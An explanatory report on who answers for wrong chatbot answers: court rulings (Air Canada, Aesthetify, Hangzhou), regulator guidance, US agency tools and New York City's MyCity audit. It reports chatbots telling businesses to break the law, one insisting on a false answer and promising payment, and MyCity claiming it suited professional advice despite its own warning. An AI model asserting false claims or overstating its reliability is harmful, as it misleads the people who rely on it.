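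The other defense matters more to who checks the answers. Air Canada said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. If that had succeeded, any company could publish unchecked answers with a link under each, and the loss would fall on customers who did not open the link, which would be most of them. Rivers rejected this defense because the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

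This reasoning would help Dana, the carer in the invented case, if a company's chatbot wrongly told her there was no earnings limit. It would help her much less if the chatbot stated the limit correctly and she lost money because neither of them had mentioned her cleaning job. Rivers also did not have to deal with a warning, and the case would have been harder if the chatbot had told every customer to confirm its answer on the linked page. Air Canada did refer to terms in its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but it never supplied the text, so he found that it had not proved a contractual defense.

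Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that offering a chatbot does not make it reasonable to rely on everything it produces. Much depends on how the company sets up the chatbot, including its branding, the subjects people are invited to ask about, and whether it has access to the customer's account. On this view, a logged-in customer who gets an answer about their own case has a stronger claim than someone who asked about opening hours on a public web page.

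### What the ruling does not settle

The decision binds no other court. Five days after it was issued, Hedley (2024) told other lawyers in a message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a "low-level decision" and analyzed the problem rather superficially. Still, Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that courts in England and Wales would reason in much the same way. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think it plausible that South African courts would too, though no reported case there has yet tested the point.

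The Legal 500 article also lists what remains uncertain: how much oversight of a generative chatbot is reasonable, how often a company should test the chatbot's answers, and which warnings work. *Moffatt* doesn't resolve any of these questions, which matter most to an operator deciding how many people to assign to checking.

The ruling also did not create a standing duty to verify the chatbot's answers. Rivers ordered a payment, but he did not order Air Canada to test the chatbot or look for other grieving passengers who had read the same sentence. The airline said it noted the fault because a customer complained. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses from AI, locates the weakness in the system itself, since the airline had a correct policy page but nothing tied the chatbot's output to it.

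### Later rulings

The closest successor to Moffatt is a German case about Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments. In April 2025 its chatbot answered questions about the company's two managing directors, doctors known from television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. It described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. Neither man is a specialist, and the last two specialist titles do not exist. Aesthetify's website had never made these claims, and the company said the chatbot was trained only on the company's own web pages and similar material.

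The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, and on May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled that the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. But after the association's first letter, the company had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. The judges took these changes as proof that Aesthetify set the limits within which the chatbot worked.

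The company also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and so know to check its answers. The court found no basis for this. It held that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans, and that a company that expected its customers to distrust the chatbot would hardly have installed one. The ruling goes further than *Moffatt*, where the airline had argued only that the right page was available.

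The Hamm court also gave some guidance on what checking is reasonable. The judges thought the company was liable whatever care it had taken, but added that it would have lost even under a test of reasonable precautions. Anyone considering cosmetic surgery would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the fix was easy, so the company should have made sure before launch that the chatbot got this right. The court left open what happens when a user's leading question, such as Dana's "since my cleaning money doesn't count", provokes the false answer.

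The association won an injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, and €260 in costs for its warning letter. The case did not directly concern compensation, because no misled patient was involved. The ruling is also not final. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reported that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

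Two weeks later, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a summary had wrongly linked a publishing house to subscription scams. According to the German broadcaster DW, Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly, but the judges rejected both arguments. The order was interim, and it protected the publishing house rather than a reader who had acted on the summary.

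The clearest ruling in the other direction comes from China and concerns a developer's general-purpose chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes the case of a Mr. Liang, who asked about university admissions and got false information about a campus. The chatbot insisted that it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that he could not reasonably treat the promise as the company's commitment. It found that the company had taken sufficient care by displaying prominent warnings and using the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. It also stressed that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

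The two approaches are easier to reconcile than they look, because the chatbots had different jobs. Air Canada and Aesthetify each offered one to answer questions about their own business, on which they were the authority, but nobody could have prepared Liang's chatbot for every question about every campus. The courts do disagree about warnings. The Hangzhou court counted a visible notice in the company's favor, while the Hamm judges did not accept that customers must check a chatbot's answers just because they generally know AI makes mistakes.

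DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided US case of this kind as of June. A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or partly someone else's fault. A claim like Moffatt's against a US federal agency would usually fail.

### What regulators now ask of companies

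British regulators have been more specific than the courts about how businesses should check their chatbots. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces UK consumer law, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even when another company supplied it. It says they should test the agent before use and monitor it afterward. Someone with appropriate experience should regularly review its answers to customers and any complaints, and the business should correct faults quickly. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

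This comes close to a standing duty to check answers, since the review does not depend on a complaint. The guidance also covers misleading omissions. It doesn't say how many conversations the reviewer should read or how often, and it is written for businesses, so an agency that pays carers' grants would need other guidance.

### Would liability drive useful chatbots away?

If a company must pay for every wrong answer, it may decide that a chatbot is not worth the risk, and the many customers who would have got correct answers would lose them. GZERO Media's *Keeping your promises* raised this worry after *Moffatt*, and the Hangzhou court cited a similar worry as a reason against strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it has been. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a German law firm's commentary on the Hamm ruling, adds that a company can hardly foresee everything its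 chatbot will produce and may learn of a violation only from the faulty answer.

One reply is that someone bears the loss either way, and without liability Moffatt would have paid for an error that only Air Canada could have prevented. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons think the tribunal decided on roughly that ground, since the airline was better placed than a customer to ensure accuracy. *Moffatt* also did not formally impose strict liability, so a company that could show careful testing would have had an argument. However, DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be moving toward strict liability for chatbots on companies' own websites.

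Companies can also insure themselves. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the insurance market Lloyd's of London introduced cover in May 2025 for claims from customers harmed by a faulty AI product. The sums at stake may also be too small to worry a large company. Few passengers would spend over a year pursuing $812, so with an airline, the greater concern is that liability gives it too little reason to check its chatbot's answers.

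Aesthetify kept its chatbot, but its filter blocks the word for a specialist altogether, even though the company has employed doctors who are specialists. A patient who asks about them may now get a vaguer answer than the chatbot could truthfully give. Operators facing liability may well keep their chatbots but make them decline more questions. The objection is strongest for a charity or small public office that earns nothing from its answers and cannot easily pay for insurance or a reviewer.

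## US federal agencies: guidance the public is urged to use but cannot rely on

A claim like Moffatt's would usually fail against a US federal agency, yet the agencies encourage people to use their automated tools. In 2021, the IRS answered only 11% of the phone calls it received and advertised its Interactive Tax Assistant on Twitter as the place to ask tax questions. Blank and Osofsky, in *Automated Agencies* (2023), interviewed officials who promoted such tools to millions of people, and some of those officials believed nobody relied on the answers.

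### Officials who thought their tools could not be wrong

ACUS commissioned two law professors, Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, to study automated legal guidance, meaning chatbots and similar tools that explain the law to the public. They surveyed the tools of every federal agency and compared the two most developed ones with the law. In the fall of 2021 they held ten interviews with officials from the IRS, the immigration agency USCIS, the student loan office Federal Student Aid, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which helps other agencies with technology. The wider project ran from 2019 to 2023, according to *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025).

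USCIS's chatbot, Emma, has answered more than 35 million questions. It identifies the topic of a typed question and shows text that staff wrote for that topic. In the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, the user picks one of 55 topics, clicks through a series of questions and reaches a screen headed "Answers". The tool had more than five million visits in 2020.

The assistant began as a tool for employees. Phone staff who looked things up in printed publications had been giving callers conflicting answers, so in 2008 the IRS gave them a program that supplied the questions to ask and the answers to give. Two years later, the IRS put a version on its website that taxpayers could use without an employee.

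Every official said that staff vetted all the replies, and none of the tools wrote its own. One official told Blank and Osofsky that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", so a bad result could only mean that the tool had matched the question to the wrong topic. Agencies therefore measured user satisfaction and how often the tool had no answer, but paid little attention to whether replies described the law fairly. In some agencies, the programmers did not know who made final decisions on legal content or who watched for new statutes and court rulings.

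### Simplexity

Blank and Osofsky call the main fault "simplexity". An agency presents complex or unsettled law as a clear rule without simplifying the law itself, which would mean changing the statute or the regulations.

Their tax example is a car salesman who wants a Master of Business Administration degree (MBA) so that he can move into management. He asks the Interactive Tax Assistant whether he can deduct the tuition. One question is whether his line of work requires the degree as a minimum qualification. It doesn't, so he clicks "no", answers a few more questions and learns that the tuition is deductible. The courts are less certain. The IRS has often challenged MBA deductions, winning some cases and losing others. The assistant did not ask why he wanted the degree, and it did not mention the disputes. (Since 2018 most employees have not been able to deduct such costs at all, so the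 example now fits only someone who is self-employed.)

Suppose he deducts $20,000 and pays tax at 22%, which saves him $4,400. If the IRS audits him and wins, he owes the $4,400 with interest, and a negligence penalty would add 20% of the $4,400, or $880. The IRS can argue against the deduction even though its own assistant's answer allowed it.

Emma's answers could mislead by leaving things out. In another of the professors' examples, a permanent resident asks whether she can leave the country for eight months to care for a sick relative. Emma replies that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent resident status. That is true, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence she needs to become a citizen. To learn this, she would have to follow a link about physical presence and read the web page that opened beneath the chat. A lawyer would probably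 have raised citizenship without being asked.

Officials kept replies short because people in their tests asked follow-up questions that the reply had already answered, which suggested that they had not read it. The alternative to the assistant might be an IRS publication of several hundred pages or an unanswered phone call, and the assistant was often accurate on simple matters such as filing deadlines. Blank and Osofsky accept these points but object that officials had not noticed the disadvantages of short answers, which mainly affect people who cannot pay a lawyer or accountant to fill in the rest.

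### Why the government can go back on its word

Estoppel is a legal rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it. It rarely works against the federal government. The leading case, *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), resembles Dana's. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder, drove a school bus part-time and received a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. When he had the chance to work overtime, he asked a Navy personnel office about the limit. An employee gave him an outdated form, which did not show that Congress had since tightened the test. Richmond took the overtime, went over the limit and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

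The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as Congress has provided by law, and the law gave him no pension for those months. If an employee's mistake could change that, employees could in effect rewrite statutes. The Court did not rule out estoppel against the government in every case, but it noted that it had reversed every such finding it had reviewed. Since a printed form from a government employee could not bind the government, a chatbot's answer is unlikely to. Courts had already held that tax pamphlets do not bind it either.

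The majority also feared that agencies would give less advice if they had to honor incorrect advice, and that people who could not afford private advice would lose the most. Commentators raised a similar worry after *Moffatt*. Blank and Osofsky think agencies would take more care over what their tools say if they were bound by it. Both effects are plausible, but greater care is more likely where an agency already depends on the tool to reduce calls to its phone lines.

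Congress has made an exception for tax penalties. Under section 6404(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, the IRS must cancel a penalty that resulted from wrong advice its officers or employees gave in writing, in response to a taxpayer's specific written request. The taxpayer must have reasonably relied on the advice and supplied adequate and accurate information. Even if the car salesman met these conditions, he would be spared only the $880 penalty and would still owe the $4,400 and the interest on it.

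A chatbot's answer probably does not qualify. It is in writing, and a typed question might count as a written request, but a program is not an officer or employee. Treasury regulations also count a reply as advice only if it applies tax law to the facts the taxpayer submitted and reaches a conclusion. Emma's general statements would fail that test. A generative chatbot that took in the salesman's circumstances and told him to claim the deduction would come much closer, and the main obstacle would be that it is not an employee. The IRS already tells users of the Interactive Tax Assistant that its answers are not "written advice". The salesman would have a better argument if an IRS employee had typed the same sentence in a live chat. When an agency replaces that employee with software, the taxpayer may lose both this legal protection and the chance that someone will notice the mistake.

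The salesman could also argue that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but only by citing a source on a closed list of legal authorities, which does not include the assistant or the IRS website.

Social Security is more generous. Under its regulations, people are not at fault for an overpayment they accepted because of wrong information from "an official source" within the agency, which helps them get the debt waived. The wording does not require the source to be an employee, so a chatbot on the agency's own site has a better chance of qualifying.

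None of these rules helps people who claim too little because of a wrong answer. The government has no reason to challenge a taxpayer who overpays or a carer who never applies, so the mistake may never be discovered.

### What ACUS recommended, and what the professors wanted

ACUS adopted Recommendation 2022-3, in 20 paragraphs, after receiving the professors' report in 2022. It warned agencies that these tools may oversimplify the law, and asked them to keep other ways for people to get help, including from a live person. The professors' article, published the following year, goes further on several points:

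| Subject | ACUS | Blank and Osofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the agency to an answer | If the agency may depart from what the tool said, announce this prominently, including in the user's written record | A statement that is the same for every user should bind the agency |
| Penalties | Consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defense, and announce the decision | Reasonable reliance should be a defense |
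| Who checks | Publish the procedures for reviewing content, with periodic evaluation by inside and outside researchers | Publish a chain of command for design, maintenance and review, and have outside experts review the tool regularly |
| Updates | Correct errors promptly, explain updates in a searchable public archive, and show the date of the latest one | Keep the same kind of archive, and put an effective date on every statement |
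| Unsettled law | Be open about the limits of the advice, and give access to the underlying law where practicable | Warn users when the law is unsettled or conflicts with the answer |
| Reaching a person | Connect users who get no answer or have difficulty with the tool | Offer contact details automatically when the tool cannot answer |

ACUS briefly listed accuracy among the aims of design and management. But the periodic evaluations are meant to ensure "accessibility and effectiveness", and nothing requires an agency to measure how many answers are right. The professors' chain of command comes closer to a continuing duty to check answers, since it would show the public who was responsible for each part of the work.

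Blank and Osofsky's proposal on binding statements would be hard to apply to a generative chatbot. They distinguish guidance that reads the same for everyone from guidance that depends on facts the user has entered, and they would not let the second kind bind an agency, because users may enter wrong facts by mistake or on purpose. A chatbot that composes its replies gives almost everyone a slightly different answer, even to a general question. An agency could therefore argue that none of these answers is binding, although a false statement that the carers' grant has no earnings limit does not depend on anything Dana typed. A sensible version of the rule would depend on whether the mistake was in the chatbot's statement of the law or in the facts the user entered, which a saved transcript would usually show.

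The recommendation is advisory. By statute, ACUS studies how agencies work and recommends improvements (ACUS, 2023), but it cannot order agencies to adopt them. Its advice may still have some effect. Blank and Osofsky mention that the Interactive Tax Assistant offered no downloadable record of a session until ACUS adopted its recommendation.

### Binding rules on checking after launch

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, can give them orders. In April 2025 it issued memorandum M-25-21 on the use of AI. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before launch, monitor its performance afterward with periodic human review, and offer people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, including their access to important government services.

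The memorandum does not settle whether a chatbot that only gives information meets that definition. If a federal agency's chatbot told Dana that she could take the extra shift, the decision would be hers, and the agency would have decided nothing about her grant. An agency that reads the definition narrowly could conclude that it has no duty to monitor the chatbot's answers. The better reading, however, is that Dana's decision is an "action" with a significant effect on her benefits.

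A separate OMB rule, section 280 of Circular A-11, applies to services the government has designated as especially important to the public. Agencies must survey the people who use these services and act on what they learn. The IRS's collection chatbot and live chat are both designated services, and TIGTA found that the IRS was breaking the rule. If the IRS had fully complied, it would have collected satisfaction ratings, which are a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

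### The tax agency's collection chatbot

TIGTA's auditors faulted that chatbot's handling of 44 of the 53 search terms they tried, and 29 of its scripted replies. The examples in their June 2026 report are unhelpful replies, such as a link to a form with no instructions for filling it in, rather than false statements of tax law. The auditors chose the search terms themselves, so the 83% failure rate does not apply to taxpayers' questions in general. But the chatbot did not recognize "debit card", a term that people who owe money might well type. The Spanish version had no search box, so users could not type a question.

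No one at the IRS had looked for these faults. Managers read one live chat a month from each employee who answered taxpayers by typing, but no one reviewed the chatbot's answers. The IRS credited the chatbots with reducing demand on its phone lines, although it had done no analysis to support this.

The IRS's usage statistics were too unreliable to have helped much. One report showed a single employee handling 603 live chats at once, on a system that allowed three. Live chat, which taxpayers reach at the end of a chatbot session, provides the access to a person that ACUS asked for. Of roughly 636,000 live chats recorded in 2023 and 2024, 54% ended unresolved, and in two-fifths of those the taxpayer left before reaching anyone. TIGTA cautions that double counting makes these figures imprecise. Since then, the number of employees answering live chats has fallen from 159 to 127.

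The IRS agreed to all nine of the auditors' recommendations and said it had repaired the broken links and the word list. Its only promise on performance standards was to look at the available data and make recommendations. None of the nine would require anyone to keep testing the chatbot's replies, so new faults could go unnoticed until the next audit.

### America.gov and who may change an answer

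The officials interviewed in 2021 wanted their agencies to vet every reply. America.gov, which launched on September 29, 2026, composes answers for the whole federal government. The administration wants the site to be the main portal for federal services, according to *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026). The site runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

The chatbot at first answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, which contradicted President Trump. Associated Press' *Trump touts America.gov* reports that refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch. The refusals were less consistent than some headlines suggested. Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, describes getting refusals at about 9:15 the next morning, while a colleague in Arkansas was still told that Biden had won. Rewording the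 question sometimes changed the response, and by the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz again. Reporters also got different results when they asked whether inflation under Biden was the worst in history. The Straits Times carried a report that the chatbot was still rejecting this claim on September 30, but a CNN reporter who asked that day got a refusal.

The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* attributes the refusals to staff at GSA, because a series of questions got answers one day and similarly worded refusals the next. That suggests a new instruction in the system prompt, the standing directions that an operator gives a model. But David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A model may by chance answer a borderline political question one time and refuse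 it the next. The two models may also behave differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. A new instruction and stored answers would explain much of the first day's confusion, but not why the chatbot started answering again. GSA did not immediately reply to questions about the chatbot's restrictions.

One refusal concerned Medicaid, the federal program that provides public health insurance for people with low incomes. On the first day, a user asked how many people would lose Medicaid and other social services under a 2025 law, and the chatbot cited an official estimate that 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034. The next day it declined to estimate the effects of legislation. Keeping forecasts out of a guide to services may be reasonable, and there is no sign that the chatbot refused to tell people whether they themselves qualified. But an instruction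 intended for political arguments could easily block practical questions about a benefit that Congress has just changed, and the operator would have to test for that.

GSA can change what America.gov's chatbot tells people by rewriting its instructions, developers by updating their models, and any agency by editing the pages the chatbot draws on. Anyone can spot an edited page by comparing it with an older copy, but the public cannot see the instructions, and the chatbot declined to share them when Lotz asked. A July 2025 executive order allows agencies to buy only language models built to be truthful and politically neutral. It does not specify which official may tell a model to stop answering a question, or whether that official must announce it.

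The White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated". If GSA had kept the public archive that ACUS recommended, anyone could have looked up whether the instructions changed on September 29, and why. Instead, the public evidence is mostly reporters' screenshots.

Records of the conversations may not exist either. According to Mehr News' *دولت آمریکا صاحب چت بات هوش مصنوعی رسمی شد*, a Persian summary of Engadget's launch report, the chatbot does not store users' messages. That protects people who type in private details, but it would also prevent anyone from reviewing the conversations later. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the National Archives advises agencies to keep AI results as records when they use them to make decisions or conduct official business. Answering the public on a government website looks like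 official business, though the advice was not written specifically for America.gov. An agency could keep dated copies of each version of the chatbot's instructions, and of the chatbot's answers to a fixed list of test questions, without storing anything that users type.

A version planned for early 2027 is supposed to let people complete applications on the site, including enrollment in Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans. People who sign up late for its medical coverage often pay a higher premium for as long as they have it. The law allows the government to undo that harm when an error by a federal "officer, employee, or agent" caused it. Someone the chatbot misled would have to argue that it counts as an agent and prove what its answer was. If the site keeps no messages, they would need a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

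## New York City's MyCity chatbot: an operator that graded itself

Unlike the IRS, which never assessed the accuracy of its collection chatbot, New York City's technology office graded its own. By 2025 it was reporting every week that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) explains why city auditors could not confirm that figure. The chatbot was gone five weeks after the report was published.

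The chatbot was part of MyCity, a website intended as a single entry point to the city's services. Mayor Eric Adams announced the chatbot in October 2023 as a guide for small business owners. The Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) ran it on Microsoft's Azure service, and it drew on more than 2,000 city web pages. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) promised "actionable and trusted information" on subjects including how to avoid violations and fines.

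At the launch, Adams said the chatbot's answers would be accurate because it would use only information that the city knew to be accurate (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told business owners they would never again waste time "going page to page".

### Advice to break the law

In March 2024 the news outlet The Markup, which published jointly with the local newsrooms Documented and THE CITY, reported what happened when its staff asked the chatbot questions that an employer or landlord might ask. These are three of the wrong answers in The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024):

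| Question | The chatbot's answer | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers? | No | City landlords may not turn tenants away because of where their income comes from, except in some small buildings that the owner or the owner's family also lives in |
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | State labor law forbids it, though tips can sometimes count toward the minimum wage |
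| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes, because no rule requires businesses to take it | A city law of 2020 requires businesses to accept cash |

Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reprinted the chatbot's full reply about tips. The reply correctly stated, based on a city page on payroll, that employers must report the tips their employees declare, but it then said employers could therefore keep a portion. The linked page did not address whether employers could keep tips. Limiting the chatbot to official pages, as Adams had described, could not prevent this kind of mistake, because the model drew a false conclusion from a correct page.

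Answers to the same question also varied. The chatbot told one reporter that landlords did have to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members at The Markup asked, all ten got the wrong answer. Other mistakes were about new rules. When Entrepreneur, a business magazine, asked whether shops had to display prices that included any credit card surcharge, the chatbot said no, although a law that took effect that February required them to.

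When a chatbot misinforms Dana about her carer's grant, she loses money. An employer who follows the advice about tips gains money, at least until someone complains, at the expense of waiters who never saw the conversation, so he has little reason to double-check the answer. The Markup could not establish whether anyone had acted on the false answers, but a business owner had already reported inaccuracies to Andrew Rigie, who heads a trade group for restaurants and bars.

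That same month, before the story appeared, Kim told a panel that the chatbot had earned the public's trust. He alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

### What the new warnings changed

The chatbot's page had always carried a small note that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". The page also suggested that users verify answers through the links provided, although many answers had none. The city strengthened the warning after the story. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that the page now called the chatbot "a beta product", told visitors to always double-check its information, and said not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

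Experiments give little reason to expect general warnings like this one to make people check more. The chatbot also contradicted the warning by answering yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice. The warning ruled out much of what the city had built the chatbot to do, since the city had advertised help with complying with its rules, which involves legal questions such as whether an employer may keep tips. Rigie, quoted in TechRadar's *Faulty AI that told people to break the law*, said that having to ask his lawyers whether an answer was correct "defeats the purpose".

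The new warnings did not correct the answers either. Days after the first story, the chatbot was still telling users that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said.

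He was right that real users ask things no tester would think of. But most people who ask whether they must accept cash don't know the answer, so they are unlikely to report a false one.

### The checks behind the warnings

Besides posting warnings, the city let users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, or fill in a form with a rating of one to five stars and a comment. OTI staff reviewed responses each week and compiled a report on the number of questions, the accuracy of the answers and the problems they found.

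Some of this work was useful. One weekly report analyzed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was and how to apply for childcare. An operator has to read its logs to find gaps like these. But the auditors do not say how staff chose the 48 questions, so the figures do not show how often the chatbot failed to answer overall.

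OTI also searched its records after the bad publicity. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told a City Council hearing in September 2024 that staff had looked up every time someone had asked one of the questions in the news reports. They found few cases beyond those already reported, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). The check was sensible, but it could only find problems that reporters had already looked for. It may also have covered only a few weeks, since the chatbot's page said the city would delete most data within 30 days.

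Fraser added that OTI had replaced the original model, GPT-3.5, with the stronger GPT-4 that summer. A month later another OTI official, Alex Foard, told the council that errors had fallen, but he had no figures and could not say what testing had preceded the launch. *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (citymeetings.nyc, 2024) records the exchange.

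When the Comptroller's auditors asked about testing, OTI gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary was too brief to show whether the test covered inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often OTI had run it.

### One set of answers, two accuracy scores

In its written reply, which the New York City Comptroller printed with the audit, OTI put the chatbot's accuracy at 95% to 99%. The auditors recalculated the weekly scores for August 2025 and got 84.8% to 92.7%. They kept OTI's grades and changed only the number by which OTI had divided its count of accurate answers.

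OTI had divided by a figure labeled "Count of User Prompts Recorded (Q&R)". The auditors divided by a larger one, "Number of User Prompts (Questions Asked)". Suppose that people asked 1,000 questions in a week, that OTI recorded 893 of them, and that staff rated 848 answers accurate. (These counts are invented to match the lowest percentage on each side.)

- Accurate answers as a share of recorded questions: 848 / 893 = 95.0%
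- Accurate answers as a share of questions asked: 848 / 1,000 = 84.8%

The gap comes entirely from the 107 questions that people asked but OTI did not record. OTI's method leaves them out, and the auditors' method counts them all as failures. The fairer method depends on what happened to those questions, which the audit doesn't explain. "Q&R" probably stands for "question and response", so these may be questions that got no reply. In that case, the lower score combines how often the chatbot answered with how often it was right. But if the chatbot did reply and the software failed to save the exchange, nobody knows whether those replies were correct. If they all were, the chatbot in this example was right 95.5% of the time.

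The auditors found a second omission, which may matter more. OTI's accuracy rate left out answers that its staff had marked "Room for Improvement". The audit does not give the number of these answers, so nobody can correct the score for them, but the effect could be large. Suppose staff rate 76 of 100 answers accurate, 4 wrong and 20 as having room for improvement. The chatbot scores 95% (76 out of 80) if those 20 are left out, and 76% if they count as failures. An answer that gave Dana the correct earnings limit but left out the deadline for reporting new hours might well be marked "Room for Improvement".

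Both calculations also depend on OTI's own judgment of which answers were accurate. Neither the audit nor OTI's reply explains what the reviewers compared the answers with, or whether anyone who knew labor or housing law took part. The false answer about tips cited a real city page, so a reviewer who didn't know the law could easily have marked it accurate.

OTI also reported "nearly zero hallucinations". It counted any false response as a hallucination, so this claim depended on the same reviewers noticing when a response was false.

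### Seventy ratings

The auditors and OTI also disagreed about what users thought. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and gave 50 of the answers a thumbs down and 20 a thumbs up. The auditors reported that 71% of the people who gave feedback were dissatisfied (50 out of 70). OTI replied that negative feedback was about 2.25% of all responses (roughly 50 out of 2,200).

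The auditors pointed out that OTI's figure counts everyone who pressed neither button as satisfied. They also noticed that OTI's weekly reports divided by the number of ratings, and that OTI switched to the larger denominator only in its reply. But the auditors' figure of 71% dissatisfied covers only the 3% of answers that users rated, so it is weak evidence about the rest. If everyone who gave no rating was dissatisfied, the overall share would be 99%.

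The estimated share of unhappy users depends on who leaves ratings. Suppose that 10% of users were unhappy, or 220 out of 2,200. If 50 of them pressed thumbs-down (23%) and 20 of the 1,980 satisfied users pressed thumbs-up (1%), OTI would have received the same ratings it did. But if happy and unhappy users were equally likely to leave a rating, those ratings would mean that 71% of all users were unhappy. Unhappy users may well be more likely to leave a rating, but the data don't show how much more likely.

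Even if every user had rated the chatbot's answers, the ratings would not have shown what share of the answers was wrong. A landlord may press thumbs-up when the chatbot wrongly tells him that he can turn away tenants with vouchers, and a restaurant owner may press thumbs-down when it correctly tells her that she must take cash. Some of the 50 negative ratings may also have been for refusals, since the chatbot often claimed to have no information on ordinary subjects such as trash collection and business licenses. Staff can still use ratings like these to decide which conversations to read first.

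### Asking the same question twice

The auditors also questioned the chatbot themselves. They asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, and the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It could not help with "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it gave a full answer when they changed the last words to "5 year old kid". Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. The auditors worried that this would disadvantage people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

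These tests cast doubt on OTI's weekly reports, because the one for August 2025 had recorded no inconsistent responses. A reviewer who reads each conversation once is unlikely to notice the inconsistency, because the first reply about trash looks like an ordinary refusal and the second like an ordinary answer unless someone compares them.

OTI fairly objected that the auditors were relying on "isolated examples without proportional context". The auditors did not report how many questions they had asked, and they acknowledged that their test results could not be projected to the whole system. The results of the reporters' 2024 questions cannot be projected either, and they also concerned an earlier version of the chatbot. OTI was also right that a generative chatbot's wording will vary from one reply to the next, but this is a weaker defense when the chatbot answers a question and soon afterward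 refuses to answer the same one.

The city also did far more checking than the IRS, and its chatbot may have been right at least 90% of the time by the end. But OTI was the only party with the conversations, so it was in the best position to show how accurate the chatbot was. The chatbot received 2,200 questions in those two months, or about 250 a week, which one person could have read in full. OTI could have given a few hundred stored answers to the agencies that enforce the rules and published the grades. The auditors didn't describe regrading any stored answers either, though that would have tested the 95% claim more directly than their new questions did.

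The auditors recommended instead that OTI conduct red-teaming, which is structured testing in which testers try to make a system fail. OTI disagreed, saying it already did this. Its evidence was the one-page summary from 2023. According to the New York City Comptroller's one-page digest of the audit, OTI rejected all seven recommendations, most of which concerned the wider MyCity project, and chose not to make any changes.

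Red-teaming would have been worthwhile, but it could not have settled the argument about accuracy. Red-teamers look for weak points, as the reporters did, so they find more failures than ordinary users would. Measuring how often the chatbot misled ordinary users would have required a representative sample of their questions.

### A beta test with no end date

The city launched its chatbot in "beta", the term software companies use for a version they release for testing before it is finished. More than two years later, OTI told the auditors that it had no plans to change the chatbot's beta status. In March 2025, while the chatbot was still in beta, OTI widened its scope by adding material from 311, the city's general information service, so people could ask about city services of all kinds.

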